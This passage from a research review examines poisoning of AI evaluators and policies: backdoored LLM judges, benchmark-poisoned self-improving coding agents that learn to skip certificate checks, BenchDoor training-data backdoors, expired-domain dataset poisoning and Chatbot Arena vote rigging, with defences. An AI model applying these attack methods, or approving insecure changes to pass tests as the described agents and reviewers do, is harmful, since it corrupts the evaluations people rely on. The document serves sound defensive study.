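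- **Partial.** The attacker works as an annotator and can also set scores, but does not choose which examples end up in the poisoned share. The team added the cue to random answers and changed their scores to 5.
- **Full.** The attacker supplies the finished judge and controls all of its training data. The team poisoned only answers that originally scored below 5, so that the cue alone explained the new score.

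The table gives the candidate's average score and the share of its answers that received a 5, before and after the attack.

| Access | Cue | Average score before | Average score after | Top scores before | Top scores after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Word | 1.31 | 2.33 | 0% | 1.25% |
| Minimal | Style | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0% | 0% |
| Minimal | Sentence structure | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0% | 0% |
| Partial | Word | 1.35 | 2.96 | 0% | 25% |
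| Partial | Style | 2.38 | 4.62 | 13.8% | 85% |
| Partial | Sentence structure | 1.38 | 1.70 | 0% | 10% |
| Full | Word | 1.51 | 4.90 | 0% | 93.8% |
| Full | Style | 1.77 | 4.00 | 5% | 62.5% |
| Full | Sentence structure | 1.77 | 4.71 | 5% | 87.5% |

In the paper's summary, the weakest attack inflates scores by 20%. That figure is the word cue's 1.01-point rise divided by the five-point maximum. The average after the attack was only 2.33, and only one answer in 80 received a 5. The average fell with the other two cues. Small changes in this table mean little, since the score before the attack varied from 1.55 to 2.38 for the style cue alone.

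Full access clearly led to false approvals. GPT-4o-mini, used as an independent judge, gave the candidate with the word cue an average score of 1.61. The poisoned judge would have approved the same candidate if a developer required an average of at least 4.

A developer who tested the judge before relying on it would not necessarily find the backdoor. On answers without the cue, the clean judge gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini 42.5% of the time, and the judge with the backdoor triggered by a word did so 45% of the time, a difference of two answers out of 80. The backdoor triggered by sentence structure would have been easier to notice, because agreement fell to 25%.

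Tong and colleagues also report that poisoning 1% of the training data is enough to triple the candidate's score. In their text, the average rises from 1.4 to 4.6, but the full results in the appendix show a rise from 2.03 to 4.54, which is slightly more than double. The 1% poisoning also visibly damaged the judge, whose agreement with GPT-4o-mini fell from 45% to 22.5%. With 10% poisoning, agreement did not change.

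### Lowering a competitor's score

In another version of the experiment, Tong and colleagues taught the judge to give the lowest score to answers containing the cue, so that a competitor would fail. This requires the competitor's model to produce the cue, so the team assumes that the competitor has unknowingly downloaded altered model weights. That is a much stronger assumption than an attacker adding the cue to its own answers.

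With partial or full access, the competitor received the lowest score on 95–100% of its answers, but the clean judge had already given it that score on 64–81%. Its average score fell from between 1.29 and 1.55 to about 1.0, the bottom of the scale. With minimal access, two cues raised the share of lowest scores by 20 to 23 percentage points, but the word cue reduced it by 24.

These results show that a poisoned judge can lower an answer's score when triggered, but they don't show that it can cause a false rejection, because a model with an average score of 1.5 would have failed any reasonable approval rule before the attack. Demonstrating a false rejection would have required a competitor that the clean judge rated highly.

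### Judges that compare two answers

Tong and colleagues also trained a judge to pick the better of two answers, and had it compare their candidate with a standard model, Gemma-9b-it. With full access and the word cue, the candidate's win rate rose from 22.5% to 95%.

The attack was much less reliable with the other cues. Even with full access, the candidate's win rate fell from 21.2% before the attack to 10% with the style cue and 6.25% with the sentence-structure cue. The successful attack also reduced the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers from 78.75% to 53.8%, close to the 50% or so expected from guessing between two answers. A developer who checked this judge on even a small set of known comparisons would probably have discarded it.

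The team tested two other kinds of evaluator with 10% poisoning. One, a guard model that decides whether a user's request is safe, passed 82.9% of unsafe requests when the cue was present, but it had already passed 45% before the attack. The other ranked documents by relevance to a search. It put the poisoned document first in 96.9% of 6,980 searches, compared with 0.7% for a clean document, so almost all of that result was due to the backdoor.

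### Averaging the weights of two models

Tong and colleagues tried three methods of detecting answers with a cue, and none was usable. One flagged 79–94% of answers with a cue but also 81–83% of ordinary ones. Another missed every answer with the word or style cue. The third, which checked for contradictions between the judge's written feedback and its score, flagged ordinary answers more often than answers with a cue.

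Removing the backdoor by model merging worked better. Merging combines two models trained from the same starting point by averaging their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the parameters of the two models, the merged model has

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

Tong and colleagues merged two poisoned judges, one that gives scores and one that compares pairs, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. Developers already merge such judges to get a single judge that can both score and compare, so the defence requires almost nothing extra.

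An invented example shows why averaging parameters might help. Suppose a judge gives the top score with log-odds of −3 without the cue, a probability of about 5%, and the backdoor adds 6 when the cue is present, raising the probability to 95%. If averaging with a clean model halves the backdoor's effect, the log-odds become 0 and the probability falls to 50%. If the poisoned model were averaged with six clean ones, the backdoor would add about 0.86 and the probability would be about 11%. In real models, halving a change to the parameters does not exactly halve its effect on the output.

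The table shows how well three defences worked against the strongest attack on the judge that gives scores.

| Defence | Average score | Top scores | Agreement with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 93.8% | 45.0% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 4.65 | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Further training on clean data | 2.79 | 6.25% | 35.0% |
| Merging | 1.62 | 0% | 53.8% |

Merging brought the average score back close to its original value of 1.51 and improved agreement. But against the attack on pairwise comparisons, it only cut the candidate's win rate from 95% to 58.8%, still well above the original 22.5%. In the minimal-access version, merging raised the win rate from 31.2% to 46.2%. According to the paper's summary, the defence reduces attack success to nearly zero, but this is true only for single scores.

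Later research on language models in general supports merging as a defence against ordinary backdoors. *Lethe* (2025) merges the suspect model with a clean one and reports that most merging methods reduced attack success below 10% in most cases. However, an attacker who expects merging can design a backdoor to survive it. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), merging reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, but a backdoor designed to survive remained almost fully effective. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies another backdoor built for merging, which worked at least 87.5% of the time when two or three models were averaged but never when seven were.

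Merging can also bring a backdoor into a clean system. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) notes that an attacker only needs to contribute one of the models that a developer merges, and that few defences exist against this attack. A developer who downloads a second judge to clean up the first should therefore get it from a source they trust.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Benchmark scores increasingly determine which version of an AI system is kept. A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives it instructions and tools. Some research agents improve themselves by rewriting that program without changing the language model. The agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, studies the record of its attempts, proposes a change to itself and tests the new version. The best-scoring versions usually become the starting point for further changes.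 The agent therefore approves changes by benchmark score in every generation, without human review.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether a poisoned benchmark could make such agents write insecure code on unrelated tasks. The attacker controls the benchmark but cannot change the original agent or its language model. The title refers to a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson described how a compiler could secretly reinsert a backdoor into every new version of itself.

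Their main benchmark has five short programming tasks in which the code must fetch data from a website. Normally, a program checks the site's certificate, which proves that the site is what it claims to be. Without this check, someone who intercepts the connection can impersonate the site. In the poisoned version, the test websites have certificates that fail the check, so only code that skips it can pass the tests. A clean version has the same tasks with valid certificates. The poisoned benchmark never explicitly rewards insecure code, and skipping the check is sometimes legitimate, for instance on a company's internal test servers.

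Roesner and Kohno attacked three agents:

- **The Darwin Gödel Machine** improves itself by writing new tools.
- **SICA**, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, mainly rewrites its own instructions. A committee of three language-model reviewers comments on each proposal.
- **Hyperagents**, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, also rewrites its instructions and is not limited to programming.

After several generations on the poisoned benchmark, each agent solved ten new tasks three times. These tasks used ordinary public websites with valid certificates, so the agents had no reason to skip the certificate check. Each figure in the last column is the number of insecure solutions from one separately evolved agent.

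| Agent | Language model | Insecure solutions out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 |

Seven of the 11 agents that evolved on the poisoned benchmark became contaminated, including all five that used SICA or Hyperagents. None of the eight that evolved on the clean version wrote insecure code on these tasks. Counting agents is more informative than counting solutions because each poisoned agent was either completely contaminated or not at all, so its 30 solutions are not independent evidence.

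Contaminated agents also skipped the check in tasks where fetching data was a minor step, such as installing a software package or looking up a city's coordinates. They skipped it in 13–15 of 15 solutions when the task mentioned a secure connection, and in 10–15 of 15 when only the web address indicated one.

### Where the benchmark attack failed

The original Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the attack. Its instructions were to look for general improvements and avoid changes that help with only one kind of task, and in preliminary runs it never proposed the kind of tool the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno therefore removed some of those instructions and added encouragement to write tools that produce reusable code. They stress that a real attacker could not do this. The successes with the modified agent show that the rest of the attack can work, but not that the published agent is vulnerable.

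Even the modified agent resisted the poisoning with two of the three language models. In one run, gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool that skipped the check by default, but never used it on the new tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that kept the check on unless someone asked to turn it off. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote insecure code in every solution under SICA and Hyperagents, whose instructions are more open-ended and do not discourage changes aimed at a particular benchmark. Roesner and Kohno caution that they often changed the model and the agent together, so they cannot say how much each contributed.

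The type of vulnerability also mattered. In early tests with the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, Roesner and Kohno dropped three other types: missing access controls, formulas that could run arbitrary code, and incomplete checks on redirected web addresses. With some combinations, the model already wrote insecure code on clean tasks, so poisoning had no insecure behavior to add. With others, the agent solved the poisoned tasks insecurely but then proposed a safe tool.

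Roesner and Kohno did further tests on a fourth type, a hidden command that makes a program return all of its records. A benchmark that merely contained this command had no effect on new tasks. When the benchmark required it, one of the two agents using Qwen3.5-397B wrote it into 12 of 30 solutions, while the other never did. SICA and Hyperagents, each run once, did not adopt it. Roesner and Kohno suggest that the models treated the command as a peculiarity of the benchmark, whereas code that skips a certificate check is familiar.

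They used these lessons to design two more benchmarks and ran each agent once. One benchmark encouraged code that accepts signed data without verifying the signature. The modified Darwin Gödel Machine wrote such code in 43 of 48 solutions, Hyperagents in 35 and SICA in 15. The other encouraged an unsafe way of loading configuration files. The modified Darwin Gödel Machine wrote insecure code in all 30 solutions, Hyperagents in 23 and SICA in 9, though Hyperagents and SICA chose a less dangerous option than the one the benchmark was meant to teach.

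### Contamination that outlasts the benchmark

Roesner and Kohno also took one contaminated agent of each kind and let it keep evolving on other benchmarks. The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30 at the end.

| Later benchmark | Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
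| General security benchmark, with an added certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Benchmark that penalizes skipping the check | 8 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents scored 100% on the clean version but continued to write insecure code on nearly every new task. The clean benchmark measures only whether the code works, and code that skips the check still works on a genuine website. An uncorrupted evaluation can therefore approve a contaminated agent, just as it can approve a policy with a backdoor, though here the harmful behaviour appears in ordinary use and needs no hidden trigger.

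SICA also achieved a perfect score on the general security benchmark. It could pass the added certificate task because nothing in the task triggered the insecure habit. The task did not mention secure connections, and the web address was not visible until the program ran. Only a benchmark tailored to the original poison had much effect, and a defender would need to know about the poison to build one. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents removed the harmful instruction. SICA made it conditional, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its insecure tool alongside a new, safe one.

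Automated reviewers did not reliably block insecure instructions. SICA's committee let them through in all three runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent described the instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a milder version, but the original remained because it passed the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was to veto security problems. It approved the first insecure proposal, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half of the resulting solutions to new tasks were insecure. In the next generation, it rejected the practice, and all the solutions were safe.

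Roesner and Kohno acknowledge that standard security scanners would easily find this vulnerability. Every task in their benchmarks pushed toward the same flaw. They did not test whether a few poisoned tasks in a large benchmark, a more realistic attack, would have the same effect. The agents are research systems, and Roesner and Kohno know of no one who uses them to write commercial software.

### Poisoned data that raise a benchmark score

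Developers also use benchmarks to decide which training data to adopt. They may train on the examples that come with a benchmark, buy or download other data that improve the score, or train on the test questions themselves. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the attacker offers data that both raise a model's benchmark score and plant a backdoor. Unlike Roesner and Kohno's attack, this one changes the language model's parameters.

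An ordinary backdoor attack aims to leave a model's usual performance intact. BenchDoor must improve it, because the improvement is what persuades the developer to use the data. If $M_0$ is the original model, $M_1$ the trained one and $B$ the benchmark, the attack counts as successful only if

$$\text{Score}(M_1,B)-\text{Score}(M_0,B)>0$$

and the trained model also shows the attacker's behaviour on most new inputs that contain the trigger.

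Wu, Hong and colleagues tested three tasks. With 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger made the model choose the first option in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. With 10% poisoned, it made the model label texts about AI as negative in a test of tweet sentiment. With 2% poisoned, it made the model refuse requests for help with preventing self-harm or drug overdoses in a test of whether models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

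The five scenarios differ in which data the attacker controls and how the developer uses that data. Combined with three tasks and two models, they give 30 configurations. Gains are in percentage points.

| Data the attacker poisons | What the developer trains on | Gain in benchmark score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The training data | 2.3–37.3 | 92–100% |
| Test set | The test examples | 19.4–53.2 | 87–100% |
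| Test set | Paraphrased test examples | 19.2–42.8 | 94–100% |
| Test set | Paraphrases, after removing close matches | 17.5–42.1 | 90–100% |
| Training data, with a hint added to both sets | The training data | 14.8–46.8 | 82–100% |

The score rose in all 30 configurations, but this does not mean that the poison improved the model. In the first scenario, at least 90% of the training data was clean, and the gain shrank as the poisoned share increased. The attacker can offer useful data because most of it is clean, though the poison makes it slightly less useful.

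Training on the test examples inflates the score with or without an attacker. Wu, Hong and colleagues show that the backdoor can survive the steps a developer might take to disguise or clean up this practice. In their tests, another language model rewrote each example, and a filter discarded rewrites that were too similar to the originals. Rewriting almost always removed triggers made of rare words or invisible characters, but triggers based on the topic or the answer format survived at least 99.5% of the time because they were part of the example's meaning or layout.

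In the last scenario, the attacker controls the test data as well as the training data. The developer keeps the two sets separate, as good practice requires, but on MMLU and the sentiment task the wording of the instructions reveals the correct answer in both sets, and the model learns to use that hint. The MMLU score rose by 36 and 44 points in the two models, compared with 2 and 4 points when only the training data was poisoned. A developer could detect the manipulation by testing the model on questions from another source.

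### When the answer key favours the backdoor

A poisoned test set can also distort comparisons between models. On the MMLU and sentiment tasks, the answer key for the poisoned items lists the wrong answers that the backdoor produces. With 10% of the sentiment items poisoned, a model that answered every question correctly would score 90%, but the two backdoored models trained directly on that test set scored 99.96% and 100%. With 5% of the MMLU items poisoned, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%, but the backdoored models scored 98.98% and 99.80%.

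A developer who chose the model with the highest score would therefore reject a perfect model in favour of a backdoored one. The same data would have corrupted both the policy and the evaluator. The refusal task is an exception because models score higher for answering harmless requests. The backdoor lowers the model's score on that task's poisoned items, so the attacker's two aims conflict.

### How much poison the attack needs

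The share of data that had to be poisoned varied greatly by scenario. When the attacker supplied separate training data, poisoning 1% of the sentiment data made the attack succeed at least 99% of the time. When the developer built the training data from the poisoned test set, the success rate was below 8% with 2% of the data poisoned, and reached 100% only at higher shares. Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that repeating or rewriting a small test set gives the model too narrow a range of triggered examples.

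The main results do not include the clean rate, which is how often the original models would have shown the attacker's behaviour without poisoning. This rate was probably low for the sentiment task, since lightly poisoned models labelled the triggered texts as negative less than 8% of the time. It is harder to judge for the other two tasks.

Wu, Hong and colleagues tried to find the poisoned examples with two standard filters. The first flags unusually worded inputs, and the second flags examples that the model fits badly. When set to wrongly flag at most 5% of clean examples, the first filter found 2.8% of the poisoned MMLU examples and none of the other poisoned examples. The second ranked almost every poisoned example as less suspicious than the clean ones, because the model had learned the attacker's simple pattern very well.

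That failure suggests flagging the examples with the lowest fitting errors instead. The poisoned examples had lower errors than the clean ones in virtually every comparison on two of the tasks, and in about 97% of comparisons on MMLU, so this filter would have found nearly all the poison. Wu, Hong and colleagues mention that reversing the filter might help, but they did not test it as a defence. An attacker who expected such a filter could vary the poisoned answers, and the filter could also flag honest examples, since many of them are easy to fit.

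### Weaker results with preference training

All 30 configurations used supervised fine-tuning. The backdoor was much weaker when Wu, Hong and colleagues used DPO instead. They poisoned 10% of the preference pairs so that the preferred answer expressed a negative view of AI that the user had not asked for.

| Model | Unrequested negative views, before | After | Gain in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
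| Pythia-2.8B | 1% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 7% | 18.3 |

Both models had learned the poisoned preference. After training, they assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. But DPO only trains a model to make one answer more likely than another, so both answers can remain unlikely and the model can write something else when it composes its own. The result does not show that preference training is safe in general, since other researchers have planted effective backdoors through DPO.

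### Poison used only for evaluation

The main BenchDoor results come from models with three and four billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems. Wu, Hong and colleagues ran each configuration once, so they don't know how much the results would vary with a different random starting point. They measured how much scores rose, but did not study whether higher scores would lead real developers to adopt the data. Reputation, cost and company rules may matter as much in that decision.

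The study examines how poison enters training, so it excludes attacks in which poisoned data are used only to evaluate a model. This leaves out the simplest attack on a benchmark, which is to change the answer key without altering any model. Suppose one model answers 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 items correctly and another answers 680. If an attacker takes an item that only the better model got right and changes the key to match the other model's answer, the better model loses a point and the other gains one. Eleven such changes, or 1.1% of the key, would reverse the ranking.

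## What has been observed in deployed systems

Researchers have shown that outsiders could alter data that developers use, and audits have found well-known benchmarks that reject correct answers by mistake. None of these studies documents a confirmed attack in which poisoned data changed whether someone approved a policy.

### Buying part of a training dataset

Many image datasets are too large to distribute, or contain pictures the publisher has no right to copy, so the publisher releases a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

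Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated how much an attacker would have to pay for expired domains that had hosted images in ten datasets. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To check whether people still requested images from such domains, they bought six for each dataset and logged the traffic. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned only error messages, so they did not poison anyone's data.

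"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a test on a private copy of LAION-400M, using images from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. A similar attack made a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90% of attempts. The second result is closer to evaluator poisoning because the filter decides which images to block.

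Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on periodic snapshots of it, and the program that makes the snapshots copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before the program copies it. Moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the false text.

Publishers can protect an image list by adding a cryptographic hash for each file, a fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. Six of the ten datasets adopted this check after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. About 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed within five months of its release, so a strict check would have discarded more than 40% of the dataset.

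This access mainly helps with policy poisoning, because developers train policies on these datasets. An evaluator trained on web data would be exposed in the same way. *BadJudge* (Tong et al.) gives the attacker this kind of access in its weakest setting.

### The number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker may need far fewer poisoned documents than earlier experiments on language models had assumed. Those experiments usually gave the attacker control of a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that is roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

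Researchers trained 72 models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

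The figure of 250 documents applies only to this narrow behaviour, which the team chose partly because they could measure it without further training. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, but later training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests. These experiments don't show how many documents would plant a more complex behaviour in a much larger model.

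These are laboratory results, and the team put no poisoned documents on the web. They make the opportunity that Carlini and colleagues found more worrying, because a larger training set may not dilute the poison. A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish would not help a bad model win approval, but it could get a good model rejected if the attacker could also insert the trigger into the test questions. The study did not test this.

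### Rigging votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes. The ranking is an influential evaluator because companies use it to market their models, and anyone who can vote can add data to it.

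Hiding the models' names is meant to prevent biased voting. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes simple classifiers that recognize a chosen model from the words in its answers, with more than 95% accuracy for most models. An attacker could use one to vote for that model whenever it appears. The paper estimates the effect by adding false votes to an offline copy of the voting record:

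| Model | Change in rank | False votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2 to 1 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 to 1 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3 to 4 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129 to 125 | 381 | 24,000 |

According to the paper's text, moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. The third row is an exception, probably because that model already had 77,509 votes. The attacker also has to enter far more prompts than votes, since the chosen model appears in only about one pair in 65.

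Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduced this waste by voting on every pair. If the attacker wants to overtake model R, a vote for R's opponent lowers R's score. Even a vote between two unrelated models can help, because their scores affect how much R's past wins count. In a simulation based on 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 false votes raised a model by about ten places with this method, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the model.

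That simulation assumed the attacker always knew which models had answered. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the attacker had to guess, and gained an average of about five places with access to the voting history and three without it. Min and colleagues also tested their classifier on answers from the real website, where it identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 correctly. They cast no false votes on the site, so their evidence for a change in rank comes entirely from simulation.

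### What the operators changed

Both teams warned the operators in 2024. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and a system for detecting suspicious users. By January 2025, the operators were adding reCAPTCHA tests and logins. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which has since been replaced, also mentions plans for statistical checks and describes the login as optional.

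Such defences can make an attack much more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates the cost without defences at about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. If the site ignored repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20, so the 45,000 prompts in the table's first row would cost about $99,000. A company promoting its own model could avoid most of that cost by hiding a watermark in the model's answers.

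Statistical checks are easier to evade. An attacker who follows the public ranking when voting on other models looks much like an ordinary visitor. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past win rates, but their attack still raised the target model by six or seven places.

Ratings based on few votes are the easiest to change. The September 2025 version of LMArena's policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. If a new model had won half of 1,000 votes against equally rated opponents, 100 false wins would raise its rating by about 32 points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The same 100 votes would add less than half a point to the rating of a model with 77,509 votes.

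### Fragile rankings without an attacker

A few honest but unusual votes can also decide who comes first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, adapted the method of *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* to find the most influential votes. They then removed those votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* gives these results:

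| Source of the ranking | Comparisons | Removed to change the top model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the two human votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it above another version of GPT-4 and into first place. (The Decoder reports the change in the opposite direction, but deleting a model's losses should raise its score.) Such upsets have a large influence because the less likely a result seemed, the more it changes the Bradley–Terry scores.

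The top two models were nearly tied, and Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes to remove, so this does not mean that two false votes could put any model first. An approval rule that required a clear lead would have treated the top two as equals before and after the votes were removed. MT-bench was much more stable, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert annotators and carefully written questions.

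### Benchmarks that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to judge whether a model can fix real software faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, covers the audit on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

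That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution except the original programmer's, a model that fixed every fault in its own way would score about 84%, and a developer who required 85% would wrongly reject it. The audit also found that some of the problems had been in leading models' training data. A model that reproduced the original fixes from its training could pass the faulty tests, and so score higher than a model that found equally good solutions independently.

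Epoch AI had a similar problem with FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics questions. Wu, Hong and colleagues mention that an internal review found errors in some of the questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 correction addressed errors in 42% of all problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 when it opened in July 2025. Where the answer key was wrong, a model lost a point for a correct answer, but the 42% figure does not measure how often this happened.

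These cases show that bad evaluation data can cause false rejections, but they are not evidence of poisoning. They also show that serious errors can remain in a prominent benchmark for months. The eleven altered answers that reversed a ranking in the earlier invented example would be easy to miss among so many accidental errors.

The SWE-bench audit was also better suited to finding false rejections than false approvals, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. Tests that accept bad solutions make a problem look easy, so this selection would tend to miss them. An attacker who wanted a bad model to pass would try to cause false approvals.

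### The search for a confirmed attack

To confirm that poisoned data changed an approval, investigators would have to find the altered records, show that someone altered them deliberately, and repeat the evaluation with clean data to see whether the decision changed. The vote-rigging simulations come closest to the last step, but the researchers supplied the false votes themselves.

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used expired domains to poison two datasets. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In the smaller dataset, they found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. In January 2025, the operators of Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have rigged live votes, but the public discussion does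 not show whether the site counted those votes.

These searches could easily have missed an attack. Carlini and colleagues inspected only a few thousand of the about 4.1 million domains in LAION-400M that had at least one changed image. They had to compare numerical summaries of the pictures because the original image files no longer existed. Outsiders cannot search private hospital records or a company's own preference data. An organization that discovered poisoning might not publish it, for fear of losing customers or encouraging other attackers.

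The lack of reports may be only weak evidence that no attacks have succeeded. If ten attacks had succeeded and investigators had a 5% chance of discovering and publicizing each one, the chance of seeing no reports would be 60%. With a 50% chance of discovery, it would be only 0.1%. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against conspicuous attacks, such as a sudden jump by a weak model to the top of a leaderboard, than against a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

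## Poisoning the evaluator compared with poisoning the policy

A poisoned evaluator can misjudge every policy it scores, but it does not change the policies. A poisoned policy keeps its fault wherever people use it and can pass an uncorrupted evaluation. No published experiment appears to have compared the approval decisions that result when an attacker has the same budget for each attack. The comparison therefore relies on calculations and on experiments that tested the attacks separately or measured something other than approval.

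### What each route requires

| | Poisoned evaluator | Poisoned policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Evaluation records, ratings, preference labels or answer keys | Training records, or the finished policy |
| Amounts that were enough in experiments | One trajectory added to 1,500, or 49, depending on the estimator | 10 of 400 rewards; 250 documents at every model size tested |
| What the attacker knew | Usually the evaluator's whole method | Sometimes only the training file |
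| How long the harm lasts | Until someone rebuilds the evaluator from clean data, though past verdicts stand | As long as anyone uses the policy |
| What would expose it | A second evaluation on separate, clean data | An honest evaluation if the policy is bad in ordinary use, or a test containing the trigger if it has a backdoor |

The amounts in the second row come from very different tasks, so they do not show which route is easier.

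The difference in the attackers' knowledge may also reflect how the studies were designed more than whether the attack targeted the evaluator or the policy. Ozisik and Thomas gave their attacker full knowledge to study the worst case, and Lobo and colleagues did so because health-care models are often public. Xu and colleagues set out to attack a learner whose algorithm they did not know. An attacker can sometimes corrupt an evaluator with very little knowledge. For example, if the evaluator averages successes and failures, changing a failure to a success raises the estimate even if the attacker knows nothing else.

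Policies are harder to poison in some tasks than in others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an attacker who can make only limited changes to the rewards to make a learner adopt a chosen policy. The result covers linear Markov decision processes, which are tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Some of these tasks are robust even when the learner takes no precautions, because any successful attack would require large changes to the rewards. For evaluators, the nearest counterpart is Ozisik and Thomas's limit on how far poisoning can move a safety test. That limit depends on how differently the old and new policies act, and they can act very differently in any task.

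The two kinds of harm also need different repairs. An analyst who finds false records in a statistical estimate can delete them and recompute it the same day. A reward model or judge that learned from false records has to be retrained. Deleting poisoned data also doesn't fix a policy that has already learned from it. False rejections may last longest, because nobody runs a rejected policy to find out that it would have worked.

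Reward models are an exception to the rule that a poisoned evaluator leaves policies unchanged, because developers also train policies on their scores.

### A worked example with two treatments

Suppose a clinic can give treatment A or B and records each outcome as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. It has 500 records of each treatment, with 300 successes for A and 250 for B. The recorded success rates, 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, are also the true rates.

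A learner that chooses the treatment with the higher average will choose A, which leads by 50 successes. Each time the attacker flips a success for A or a failure for B, the lead shrinks by one, so 50 flips produce a tie and 51 make the learner choose B.

The evaluator estimates a treatment's success rate from its 500 records and subtracts the Hoeffding margin for 95% confidence:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 500}}\approx 0.055$$

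B therefore needs an observed rate of about 0.655, or 328 successes, to pass a standard of 0.60. It has 250, so the attacker has to flip 78 failures to successes. Getting A rejected against a standard of 0.50 takes only 23 flips. A's lower bound is 0.545, and it falls below 0.50 once A has 277 successes or fewer.

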